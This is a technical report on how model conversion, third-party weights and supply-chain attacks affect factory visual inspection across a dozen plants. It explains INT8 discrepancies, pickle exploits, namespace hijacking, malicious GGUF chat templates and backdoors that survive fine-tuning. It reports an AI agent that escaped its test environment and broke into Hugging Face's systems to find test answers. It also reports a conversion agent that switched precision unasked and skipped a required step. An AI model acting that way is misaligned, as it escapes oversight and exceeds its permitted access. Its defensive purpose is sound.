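The decision on one image changed with TensorRT's default settings because they allow TF32, a shortened number format, even when the engineer has asked for FP32. That is hardly a concern for most plants. INT8 has a larger effect, and the ONNX Runtime row shows why a plant may miss it. About 320 decisions changed, but accuracy barely moved because the converted model corrected 102 of the original's errors and made 114 new ones. In the remaining cases, one wrong label replaced another. An acceptance test that reports only the share of correct verdicts would correctly show that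 the two models are about equally accurate, but it would not reveal that they disagree on one image in 25.

Changing only the calibration images has an effect of similar size. When Rane repeated the ONNX Runtime conversion with another 256 calibration images, the two INT8 versions disagreed on 3.44 per cent of the photographs. A record that lists only "ResNet-50, INT8" is therefore not enough to recreate the model that a plant tested.

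Conversion harmed other networks much more. INT8 conversion with TensorRT changed 98 per cent of the decisions of EfficientNet, a smaller classifier, and cut its accuracy by 84 percentage points. Even a short acceptance test would catch a drop that large if someone ran it on the converted model.

The processor can also affect which labels a converted model gives. Shin ran one INT8 file of ResNet-50, with all its scales fixed, on different devices and compared their labels for 1,000 images. A Raspberry Pi and a Jetson processor that used the same integer kernel agreed on all 1,000. Devices with different kernels agreed on 958 to 965. In FP32, every pair that Shin compared agreed on all 1,000. The INT8 differences arise when the processor scales each integer sum back down to 8 bits and has to round it. The sums themselves are exact in any order as long as they do not overflow.

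Shin also found a far more dangerous failure. A Qualcomm chip did not use the scales in the file, and accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 per cent, but the model compiled and ran without an error message. The compiler for another maker's chip rejected the same kind of file, which is much better for a plant because nobody can accidentally put a model into production if it does not compile.

### What NVIDIA guarantees

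NVIDIA's *Precision Control* explains that TensorRT engines from separate builds typically do not give bit-identical results. An engineer who needs the same kernels each time can use an editable timing cache, a file that records TensorRT's choice for each layer and can impose that choice on the next build.

Once an engine exists, the guarantee is much stronger. According to NVIDIA, the same input in the same runtime environment gives the same output, unless the model has a layer that generates random numbers or one that may write several values to the same place. The result for an image can also change if the software processes it in a batch and its position or the other images in the batch change. If the housing company's line sends two photographs at a time, an engineer who later repeats the test one photograph at a time may get slightly different scores.

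By default, an engine needs the same type of device, operating system and TensorRT version as the computer that built it. Yoo, Roy and colleagues (2026) offer a useful comparison in *Energy-Efficient Operation of Neural Operators for Virtual Sensing*, although their network predicts flow in a heat exchanger and does not classify images. When they moved it from a workstation to a Jetson, all 310 outputs differed in at least some bytes, but the effect on the error was negligible. Repeated runs on the Jetson matched byte for byte. An engineer can therefore require exact equality when checking an engine against its own earlier outputs, but needs to allow a tolerance when comparing different devices.

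In version 10 of TensorRT, separate builds could select kernels of different precision, according to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*. Since version 11.0, the model file has to state the precision of every value, which removes one source of variation. Updates can also introduce faults. In version 11.3.0, engines built to let engineers replace the weights later could give wrong numbers because of a bug, which NVIDIA fixed in 11.4.0.

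### What half a per cent means on a production line

Suppose a plant inspects 50,000 parts a day and replaces its validated engine with one that gives a different result for 0.5 per cent of them. The replacement would change 250 decisions a day, though some of those changes would be improvements.

The real number could be much lower, because the studies above used classifiers with many categories, and a two-class inspection task produces fewer near-ties. Rane gives the example of a dog photograph for which the original network's top result was "golden retriever" at 14 per cent, followed by "cocker spaniel" at 12 per cent. In an INT8 version, the spaniel came first. The top category among a thousand can have a very low probability, but when the only categories are "good" and "defective", one of them always has at least 50 per cent, and a well-trained model gives most parts a score near 0 or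 1.

A decision changes only if the score crosses the threshold. In the later TensorRT study by Shafi and colleagues, the probabilities from two ResNet-18 engines differed by 0.001 to 0.007 where their labels disagreed. If differences at the housing company were as small, only housings with scores between 0.493 and 0.507 could cross the threshold. If one housing in 1,000 scored in that range, the decision could change for at most 50 of 50,000 housings.

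The rate could also be higher. A plant that lowers its threshold to catch more defects may move it into the range where many good parts with slight marks score. A new product with many borderline scratches also puts many scores near the threshold, and conversion to INT8 can shift scores more than a change of kernel does. In a two-class task, every changed decision either corrects an error or creates one, because there is no second wrong label to switch to. The plant has to measure the rate on its own parts.

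### Differences in resizing and colour order

Rane gave every converted model the same prepared images, so the rates in the table don't reflect differences in image preparation, another common source of trouble. Python code usually prepares the images during development, while the line computer may use a different program written for speed. If the two programs prepare a photograph differently, the engine can give different answers even when it is a perfect copy of the original.

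Colour order is easy to get wrong. PyTorch's pre-trained models take colours in the order red, green, blue, but OpenCV, a widely used image library, loads them as blue, green, red. If the order isn't corrected, a rust stain with red, green and blue values of 150, 90 and 50 reaches the network as blue. The mistake has little effect on clean grey castings because their three values are nearly equal, so the line may work well on them for weeks and then fail on the first rusty batch.

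Resizing can remove a defect from an image. If a program shrinks an image from 2,240 to 224 pixels across by keeping every tenth column, it will miss a vertical crack three pixels wide in 7 out of 10 positions. A program that averages each group of ten columns would usually preserve the crack as a faint grey line. Both programs produce an image of the right size, so the engine accepts either.

Software can also misread a converted model's output. Rane notes that a LiteRT model converted to INT8 may return a raw 8-bit code, which is meaningless as a score until the software applies the scale and zero point.

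People are starting to hand such conversions to AI agents, which can make the same kinds of mistake. In *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), an agent converting a model with TensorRT wrongly concluded that the hardware did not support FP16 and switched to FP32 without being told to. It also skipped a step its instructions required, which was to adapt the data layout. After being corrected, the agent finished the job in FP16.

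### The artefact to validate

The acceptance test should run on the line computer, with the same engine, preprocessing, label file and threshold that the line will use to inspect parts. Testing the weight file or the ONNX file is useful during development because it shows whether the model has learned the task. But it cannot reveal a bad calibration, a chip that ignores the scales or a swapped colour order, because these faults are introduced later.

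Testing only the last conversion is not enough either, because it can miss failures at earlier steps. *PanoDent-KD* (2026), which describes a detector for dental X-rays, compared the model's predictions at several points between a desktop computer and a small Jetson. The final step, from PyTorch to TensorRT on the Jetson, passed easily, with 5,961 detections matching out of 5,977 before conversion and 5,975 after. Two earlier comparisons failed their thresholds, so the paper does not claim that the Jetson reproduces the desktop results.

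For the housing company, the cheapest solution is to buy 12 identical line computers with the same software. It can then build one engine, test it at the lead plant and copy it to the other plants. All 12 copies will have the same hash, so the company can record the hash of the engine itself. Cameras and lighting still differ between plants, so each site needs some testing of its own.

If the computers differ, each plant has to build its own engine, and the lead plant's certificate does not cover the other eleven. The company should then run the lead plant's test images through every new engine and check both the overall accuracy and each verdict that changed. It also needs a record of which ONNX file, calibration images, precision and compiler version went into each engine, because the engine's hash alone does not identify its source. The same applies when a technician rebuilds an engine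 after a repair, because the new engine is untested even if the ONNX file is the approved one.

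## How third-party weights carry one fault into many plants

Even if the housing company tests each engine on its own line computer, all 12 engines are built from one ResNet-50 file on a model hub. If a fault in that file survives fine-tuning, it reaches all 12 plants, and comparing the plants will not reveal it.

### How plants come to share a backbone

Software libraries make a few backbones very easy to get, so more people use the same ones. One popular source is timm, an open-source library of vision models. According to timm's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k*, one line of code containing the model's name creates a ResNet-50 and loads the trained weights.

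In 2024, a timm collection on Hugging Face listed this ResNet-50 with 13 million downloads. TechForDev's *resnet50.a1_in1k*, a later entry in an online directory, lists 1.5 million all-time downloads, which cannot be right if the earlier number was. Both are probably monthly figures, since Hugging Face usually displays downloads from the past month. Neither is a good measure of how many factories use the file, because an automated software test that downloads it every night adds about 30 downloads a month.

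Two plants can also share these weights without knowing it. LibreYOLO, another vision library, republishes them as "LibreResNet50". It adds metadata to the file but leaves the weights unchanged, and the outputs are identical to timm's. zeromodels' *resnet50_a1_in1k* is a conversion of the same weights for Keras, an alternative to PyTorch. The repackaged files have different hashes from the original, so two suppliers who compared hashes could wrongly conclude that their models have separate origins.

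Documentation often does not show where a model came from. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) describes a collection of vision models from Hugging Face. About half appeared to have been trained on versions of ImageNet, and the publishers of the other half gave no information. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 95 developers who reuse language models, of whom only 31.4 per cent trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. If vision engineers behave similarly, a plant that buys a finished model may know which supplier trained it but not which backbone the supplier started from.

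System integrators, the firms that build inspection stations for manufacturers, can spread a backbone to more plants. An integrator whose model works on castings has good reason to start the next foundry's project from it. A car maker may buy pump housings from two foundries so that one can keep supplying them if the other has a problem. If both foundries use the same integrator, their inspection lines could miss the same defects.

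### The arithmetic for 12 plants

Suppose each plant has a 2 per cent chance per year of installing a bad weight file, meaning one with a fault that the acceptance test misses. The 2 per cent figure is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

If the 12 plants use independent sources, the chance that all of them stay clean is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times:

- chance that at least one plant has a bad file = 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5 per cent
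- chance that all 12 have one = 0.02¹² ≈ 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is practically zero

If all 12 plants use one shared source, the file is either good everywhere or bad everywhere, so the chance that at least one plant is affected and the chance that all 12 are affected are both 2 per cent a year. The expected number of affected plants is 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 per year, whether the plants share a source or use separate ones.

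With independent sources, the company would have trouble about every five years, nearly always at a single plant. The other eleven could take over part of its production and re-inspect its stock. With a shared source, trouble would occur about once in 50 years, but no plant would have a working inspection line. A recall would then cover every housing the company had made since the file was installed.

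Safety engineers describe cases in between with a standard measure called the beta factor, β. It is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause failures, which hit several similar components together. If two pressure sensors on a boiler have a β of 0.1, one in ten of a sensor's failures also disables the other. For the housing company, the yearly chance of a bad file reaching all plants is β × 2 per cent, and each plant's yearly chance of a bad file of its own is (1 − β) × 2 per cent.

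| β | At least one plant affected | All 12 affected | Expected number of plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent sources) | 21.5% | practically 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 19.7% | 0.2% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 1.0% | 0.24 |
| 1 (one shared source) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.24 |

Even a small β matters for the chance of losing all 12 plants. At a β of 0.1, that chance is a tenth of what it would be with a single source, whereas with fully independent sources it is negligible. A β of 0 is hard to achieve because 12 different backbones may all have been trained on ImageNet.

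The beta factor was designed for redundant equipment, and it applies most directly when a plant installs a second model as a safeguard. Suppose each model misses 5 per cent of defective housings, and the line rejects a housing if either model does. If the misses are unrelated, both models miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent. If a fifth of each model's misses come from a weakness in a shared backbone, both miss 0.01 + 0.04² = 1.16 per cent, more than four times as many. A company buying a second model therefore has reason to ask where that model's backbone comes from.

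Sharing weights can still be the better choice, because a company can examine one file far more thoroughly than 12. If this cuts the yearly chance of a fault from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the expected number of affected plants falls from 0.24 to 0.06. Popular weights also have many users who would notice a gross fault, though they are less likely to notice one that appears only on grey castings under factory lights.

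### Backbones that are right for the wrong reasons

A shared fault can arise without an attacker. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the body language of the people watching. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in models that learn without labels for the final task, including backbones that many users build on.

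In their first case, they trained a classifier to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using features from PubMedCLIP, a backbone trained on radiology images and their captions. Its average accuracy over the two classes was 88.6 per cent. However, the images came from two collections, and the classifier got every image from one right but only 75.2 per cent of those from the other, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative images.

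To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity between pairs of images back to the pixels that produced it. PubMedCLIP rated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar partly because both images had writing on them. The classifier inherited this reliance on writing from the backbone.

The researchers then tested three general-purpose backbones and a conventional one trained on labelled photographs. All four are ResNet-50 networks and differ only in their training. They trained two classifiers on top of each backbone, one for eight kinds of truck and one for 16 kinds of fish. The backbone CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, relied on a logo in the corner of some garbage truck photographs. All three general-purpose backbones responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish. The next table gives the accuracy in per cent on the original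 test images and on images where the shortcut no longer helps.

| Backbone training | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Labelled photographs | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The weaknesses differ by training method. CLIP lost 4.5 points on trucks when the logo stopped being informative, while Barlow Twins lost none on trucks but 7.5 on fish. Plants that use the same network design with differently trained weights would therefore share only some weaknesses, which lowers β.

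A foundry could have the same problem if its inspectors mark defective castings with chalk before someone photographs them for training. A model built on a backbone that responds strongly to writing could easily learn to detect the chalk instead of the cracks. The acceptance test would not expose this if its images came from the same batch of marked castings. On the line, the castings have no chalk on them, so the model would miss cracks like those it caught in the test.

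Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the internal features that respond most to text. After the repair, its accuracy on trucks was 85.2 per cent on the original images and 85.0 per cent with the logo. They argue for repairing the backbone because every model built on it benefits, whereas a repair to one classifier has to be repeated for the next. But a known flaw can persist for a long time, because retraining a large backbone is expensive and publishers release new versions only occasionally. A plant that has already fine-tuned the old backbone would also have to start again from the repaired one.

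### A better resizing method that hides defects

The same study includes an industrial case based on five product categories from MVTec AD: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. It uses a simple anomaly detector called D2Neighbors. Much like PatchCore, D2Neighbors scores a new image by its distance from images of good products, but it compares raw pixels instead of a backbone's features.

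D2Neighbors at first had an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of defects that a model catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. Kauffmann and colleagues found that part of the anomaly score came from fine, grainy background detail unrelated to the defects. They then switched the resizing from a method that keeps single pixels to one that averages neighbouring pixels, which improves the picture by smoothing out the grain.

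The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Without the grain, every image scored lower, and the scores of many defective products fell below the threshold.

D2Neighbors has no pre-trained backbone, so its drop is not evidence of a fault in third-party weights. PatchCore does have one, and its F1 score fell less, from 0.92 to 0.85, under the same change in resizing. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute PatchCore's drop to the same fine detail, but they did not test how much of the drop comes from the backbone. When they blurred the images slightly before analysis, PatchCore scored 0.97 with the old resizing and 0.96 with the new.

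The cause in this case was an ordinary software setting, which could affect many plants at once. The smoother method is the default in the version of PyTorch's image library that the study used. If the housing company's central team switched to it in a routine update, reject rates would fall at all 12 plants together, so a manager comparing the plants would see nothing unusual at any one of them.

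### The same name on different networks

A company might try to lower its β by getting its models from different hubs. It would need to know what it is getting, and model names are a poor guide. In *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues (2022) compared 36 image classification designs that at least two of four hubs (TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras and ONNX) offered under the same name.

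For 12 of the 35 designs with published accuracy figures, the best and worst versions differed by more than 0.96 percentage points on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, scored 76.6 per cent in Keras's version and 78.31 per cent in PyTorch's. PyTorch's smaller ResNet-101 beat the Keras ResNet-152. The hubs reported these accuracies themselves, and Montes and colleagues did not remeasure them.

They did examine the networks directly, and found larger differences there:

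- The ONNX hub offered version 1.1 of a small network called SqueezeNet under the name of version 1.0. PyTorch's real version 1.0 needs 2.31 times as much computation.
- PyTorch's AlexNet has 64 filters in its first layer, while the paper that introduced AlexNet describes 96.
- The Keras version of ResNet-50 V2 has connections that the original paper does not mention. It needs less computation than the ONNX version and is slightly more accurate, at 76 against 75.81 per cent.

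None of these differences is a dangerous fault, and the hubs may have corrected some of them since 2022. But they could mislead a plant that replaces a lost file with one of the same name from another hub.

Even within one hub, it can be hard to tell how two sets of weights for the same design differ. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compared older and newer weights for 20 of PyTorch's designs and notes that PyTorch does not always disclose exactly how the training differed. An engineer who wants to know whether two sets share a weakness may have to test both.

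### Model files that run code

A model file can also harm a computer before the model analyses any images. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and these can call any function that Python can reach. An attacker can add an instruction that downloads and starts a program. The program runs with the engineer's access rights as soon as the engineer loads the file, and the model can work normally afterwards.

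At the housing company, code in a malicious pickle file would run only on the central team's computer. But every plant gets its models from that team, so the attacker could replace the next ONNX file before the team sends it out. If the company had instead let each line computer download a PatchCore backbone, the code would run on all 12 lines.

Safetensors, a newer format, removes this risk by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The security blog Hive Security recommends it over pickle. For files available only as pickle, the blog recommends a restricted PyTorch mode that loads weights and refuses other objects. Many publishers offer both formats. timm's *resnet50.a1_in1k* repository has a 102 MB safetensors file and a pickle file, so the plant's software determines which one it loads.

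The safe format protects only against code in the weight file itself. Some models on Hugging Face need the publisher's own Python code to load, and a program that permits this runs whatever the publisher wrote. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* excluded such models from its collection, and a plant could do the same.

### Publisher names that someone else can register

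On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes its account, others can register the publisher's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker can exploit this.

The attacker registers the abandoned account name and uploads a malicious model under the old model name. Any program that requests the model by name then receives the attacker's version. If the publisher had only deleted the account, downloads would have failed in the meantime and users would have noticed. The danger is greater when the publisher first moved its models to a new account, for instance after a merger, because Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one and downloads keep working. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirection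 stops and the same request fetches the attacker's model without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that list Hugging Face models in their catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues included models whose publishers no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of those publishers' names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their own computer. When they deployed the models from the catalogues, the code ran and gave them access to the machines hosting the models. They removed the code afterwards.

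Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names anyone could register. They demonstrated the method but do not report that criminals had used it. Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models since they reported the problem in February 2025, but in September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano considered the underlying risk unsolved.

A customer who gets a Hugging Face model through a large cloud company's catalogue may see only that company's name. A plant that chose two cloud providers to be safe could receive the same compromised model from both.

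Pinning helps because a commit's identifier depends on the repository's contents, so the attacker's repository would not contain the pinned commit and the download should fail. Saraf and Balassiano also advise companies to scan the model and then keep their own copy, so they don't depend on what happens to the name.

### The Ultralytics attack of December 2024

The incident closest to factory vision involved a software library rather than a model. Ultralytics publishes YOLO, a widely used family of networks for detecting objects in images, and a Python library for training and running them. The library had 61 million downloads at the time, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

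On 4 December 2024, an attacker proposed two changes to an Ultralytics project on GitHub. The attacker had hidden a command in each change's branch name, and the project's automatic build system ran it. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), published by PyPI, the site that distributes most Python software, explains that the attack targeted the build system's store of temporary files. The malicious code entered the package during the build, so a programmer reading the public source code would not have found it.

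The first two malicious versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, started a cryptocurrency miner whenever someone created a YOLO model. Ultralytics published clean versions, but the attacker then released two more malicious ones, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. According to PyPI, the attacker released these using an old access key that nobody had revoked. Version 8.3.45 sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to the attacker.

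Schulz and colleagues could read some of the data that the attacker had collected. The first 100 messages from Linux computers arrived within 43 seconds. Each computer sent two messages, so these came from about 50 machines. Almost half of all recorded messages from Linux and Mac computers came from GitHub's build servers, which install the newest version of a library automatically. The malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours in total.

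The attacker did not change any model. Some users suspected the YOLO weight files because scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several, but Schulz and colleagues examined the alerts and concluded that they were false. A company that checked only the hashes of its weight files would have found them all correct while malicious code in the library that loaded them was stealing its passwords.

A line computer without internet access would have been safe unless a technician updated it during those hours. The engineering office is more exposed. An attacker with a stolen key to the housing company's file server could have replaced the ONNX file for all 12 plants. PyPI recommends that developers fix the exact version and hash of every library they use. A company that had done this would not have installed the malicious versions automatically.

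### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability when the agent escaped from its test environment and went looking for the solutions to the test.

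The agent got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, and two weaknesses in that process let the agent read secret keys and run its own code. From there it moved into other internal systems. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it also gained write access to a few of the company's source code repositories.

A plant needs to know whether the agent changed any models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a more detailed account that Hugging Face published later that month. According to that account, the only customer content the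 agent accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test, and the attack affected no other public models or datasets.

I find this fairly reassuring, because the agent's aim is known and altering vision models would not have served it, but the evidence comes from Hugging Face's own investigation. A plant that recorded the hash of its backbone before 9 July can check by downloading the same pinned version again and comparing hashes. The intrusion also shows how widely a hub could spread one fault. Someone with the same access who wanted to alter popular weights could have affected companies that have nothing else in common.

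### Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million

Attackers can also upload malicious models to the hub without breaking in. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that five of them, or about one in 655,000, were malicious and had 2,428 downloads in total.

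All five held language models in GGUF, a format people use to run such models on their own computers. The number covers only GGUF files with a particular kind of attack and leaves out faults in the weights themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many vision models on the hub are malicious.

Each GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation before the model processes it. The attackers changed the templates to secretly add instructions. In three of the repositories, a certain phrase from the user triggered an instruction to download and run a script. In the other two, the attackers attached a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely to the end of the model file. Software that loads GGUF files ignores anything after the weights, so the models worked normally.

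In those two repositories, the attacker uploaded the models and later changed the templates, on the day of the scan. The new templates added an instruction to begin each answer with a command that would unpack the hidden program if the user copied and ran it.

This exact trick would not work on an inspection line, because a vision model has no chat template and writes no answers. But an attacker can delay the harmful change in any kind of repository. If a company scans a backbone once and then lets its software fetch the newest version, it may end up using a file it never scanned. Pinning the version would keep the scanned file in use.

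### What safe formats and scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and displays the results. For a pickle file, the scan lists the Python functions and object types that the file will use. The list for timm's ResNet-50 has four entries, including two ordinary containers for numbers, and Hugging Face labels the file safe. A function that starts other programs would be a clear warning in such a list.

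Some functions are harder to judge. The false alarms about Ultralytics came from "getattr", which retrieves a named part of a Python object. The YOLO files used it to fetch a normal part of the network, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. A strict scanner will therefore flag some harmless models, and engineers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the scanner's warnings.

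Scanners can also miss hidden programs. One of the two Windows programs was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The other was followed by half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would find nothing. The safetensors loader prevents this method by rejecting any file that the weights do not fill exactly.

| Problem | Safetensors | Scan of the model file |
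|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when a pickle file loads | prevents it | often catches it |
| Program attached after the weights | loader refuses the file | may catch it |
| Malicious code in a software library | no protection | no protection |
| Clean but different weights under the same name | no protection | no protection |
| Blind spot or backdoor in the weights | no protection | no protection |

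The last row includes both the unintended weaknesses that Kauffmann and colleagues found and backdoors that an attacker trains into a model. In either case the file contains only ordinary numbers in the right places, so a scanner cannot tell that some of them are harmful.

The housing company can deal with the first two rows with little effort by downloading the backbone once, in safetensors, and distributing it from its own server. This also protects it if someone else takes over the publisher's name. But all 12 plants then depend on one copy, so β is 1. The company should use some of the effort it saves to test that copy with images unlike those in the acceptance test, such as castings with chalk marks, rust or a different background. It should also know which plants to call if the copy is bad.

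## Hidden triggers in pre-trained weights and why acceptance tests miss them

The housing company can test its backbone with chalk marks and rust because an engineer can guess that these might confuse it. A backdoor is harder to find because an attacker has chosen the pattern and keeps it secret. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern in a trained network that causes unexpected behaviour only when a specific trigger appears in the input. One example is a face recognition system that identifies anybody as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is on or near the face. On the casting line, the trigger might be a small mark, and a backdoored classifier would give any housing with that mark a score near 0, no matter how long its crack is.

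### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them in this way:

- clean accuracy = ordinary images judged correctly ÷ all ordinary images
- attack success rate = triggered images that get the attacker's answer ÷ all triggered images

An attacker wants both a high attack success rate and high performance on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues report that BadNets, an early attack on a network that reads handwritten digits, had a success rate above 99 per cent and did not affect performance on ordinary digits.

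In a two-class task, the attack success rate can look high even when there is no backdoor. Suppose the company adds a meaningless mark to photographs of 100 good and 100 defective housings and runs them through a classifier with no backdoor. The classifier passes all 100 good housings and misses 5 defective ones. If the attacker's target class is "good", the success rate is 105 out of 200, or 52.5 per cent. A stricter measure, the flip rate, is the share of all defective housings that the model rejects without the mark but passes with it. Here it is zero, because the classifier misses the same 5 housings without the mark.

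### Why ordinary test images are not enough

An acceptance test measures clean accuracy. A backdoored model can pass it honestly, since it really does inspect ordinary housings well.

A larger test helps very little. Suppose one housing in 10,000 has a stain that resembles the trigger. A test with 380 parts, the number Krishnaraj and Chopade used for their injector needles, has a 3.7 per cent chance of including such a housing (1 − 0.9999³⁸⁰). For a 95 per cent chance, the company would need about 30,000 housings. Even then, it might see only one wrong verdict, which would look like any other mistake. If the attacker picks a trigger that never occurs by chance, no number of ordinary housings will reveal it.

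Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. A 4 × 4 pixel patch, with each pixel black or white, can have 65,536 patterns and fits into a 224 × 224 pixel image in 48,841 positions, which makes 3.2 billion combinations. At 100 images a second, testing them all on one photograph would take just over a year, and the test would still miss a 5 × 5 pixel trigger or one in colour.

### A backdoor that appears after clean fine-tuning

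Fine-tuning on clean images used to offer some protection, because it can overwrite the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. The success rate of Latent, an older attack, fell from 99 per cent to zero when the user fine-tuned all the layers. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that survives full fine-tuning.

The attacker in this study publishes a backbone that looks like an ordinary one trained on ImageNet. The user downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean images, which the attacker cannot see or change. The backdoor is dormant in the published file, and the user's fine-tuning activates it. With a ResNet-50 and satellite photographs, the trigger worked on 0.01 per cent of images before fine-tuning and on 87.05 per cent afterwards. The fine-tuned model classified 92.87 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, about as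 many as models with older backdoors.

The next table compares the success rates, in per cent, of the new attack and three earlier ones that also aim at a particular answer, measured after clean fine-tuning. The attacker's chosen answer was "parking lot" for the satellite photographs, which have 45 classes, and "no tumour" for the microscope images of tissue, which have two.

| Network and images | New attack | FAB | Hibernated | Latent |
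|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, satellite | 87.05 | 22.40 | 12.30 | 2.26 |
| CLIP, satellite | 60.41 | 2.01 | 2.10 | 1.88 |
| ResNet-50, tissue | 97.78 | 97.42 | 97.33 | 50.66 |
| CLIP, tissue | 73.30 | 59.88 | 53.10 | 49.39 |

Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 97 per cent for their attack and say that earlier attacks often drop to between 1 and 3 per cent. Both statements are correct, but the figures come from different rows of the results table. With 45 classes, about 2 per cent of the satellite photographs would be classified as "parking lot" even without a trigger, so a rate of 1 to 3 per cent means the trigger has no effect. On the tissue images, where the new attack did best with ResNet-50, two of the older attacks did practically as well.

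The tissue task is the closer match for the casting line because it also has two classes and the attacker wants a bad sample to pass as a good one. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on tissue images from some hospitals and tested it on images from another. The flip rate was 72 per cent for the new attack, 63 per cent for Hibernated and 2 per cent for Latent, although Latent's ordinary success rate was 57 per cent. The new attack's main advantage over Hibernated in this task is concealment. Before fine-tuning, the Hibernated trigger already worked on 83 per cent of the tissue images, while the new trigger's success rate was close to chance.

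A large set of fine-tuning images does not seem to protect the user. In a test with house numbers, the user had about 200 times as many images as the attacker, and the trigger still worked 55 per cent of the time. Updating only 2.5 per cent of the network's weights did not help much either. In a single run, the trigger also worked 55 per cent of the time.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must foresee the user's task and the class to target, and must collect some similar images. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. They prepared one backbone with photographs of house numbers and then fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. The ten classes were the same, but the pictures looked so different that the flip rate fell from 45 to 0.04 per cent.

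In the housing company's case, this is a real obstacle for an attacker. A stranger who hides a backdoor in a popular ResNet-50 does not know that somebody will use it for pump housings, and public photographs of other castings may look too different. A system integrator or a former employee would know the task and might have suitable images. The study used no factory images, so it is unknown how well the attack would work on castings.

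The attack also left a trace in the ResNet-50's accuracy. The backdoored version classified 75.58 per cent of the ImageNet photographs correctly, while PyTorch reports 80.86 per cent for the study's starting weights. Some of the gap may come from differences in the test set-up, but it would give an engineer reason to investigate. Comparing accuracy in this way takes little effort, but it works only if a trusted source has published the correct figure. It would probably have missed the backdoor in CLIP, where the backdoored version scored 85.64 per cent and the best version in the study scored 85.93.

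### Whether such a trigger can exist on a real part

The trigger in this study is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. Jin and colleagues added it to the image files and did not print or photograph it. Producing it on a casting with paint or a sticker seems close to impossible. Somebody would have to change the brightness of the metal by up to 3 per cent at thousands of points, and each point would have to land on the right pixel. The pattern also covers the background, which is not part of the casting.

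Adding the pattern after the camera has taken the picture, for instance in the software that resizes the image, is much easier. But someone with that access could also replace the picture with a stored photograph of a good housing, which needs no backdoor. The backdoor would mainly make the manipulation harder to notice, because the operator would still see the right housing on the screen.

Random noise is not a useful defence. On satellite photographs, weak noise (a standard deviation of 0.02) left the attack's success rate at 92 per cent. Noise of 0.10 cut it to 36 per cent and noise of 0.20 to 4 per cent, but at 0.20 the model judged only 51 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly.

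Other backdoors use physical objects as triggers. Abbasi and colleagues describe experiments with sunglasses, stickers and Post-it notes, which were often highly effective but depended on placement, viewpoint and image quality. These conditions vary for a street camera, but an inspection station holds the part, camera and lighting as steady as it can. A physical trigger might therefore work more reliably there than outdoors, although none of these experiments took place in a factory.

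### Object detectors and anomaly detectors

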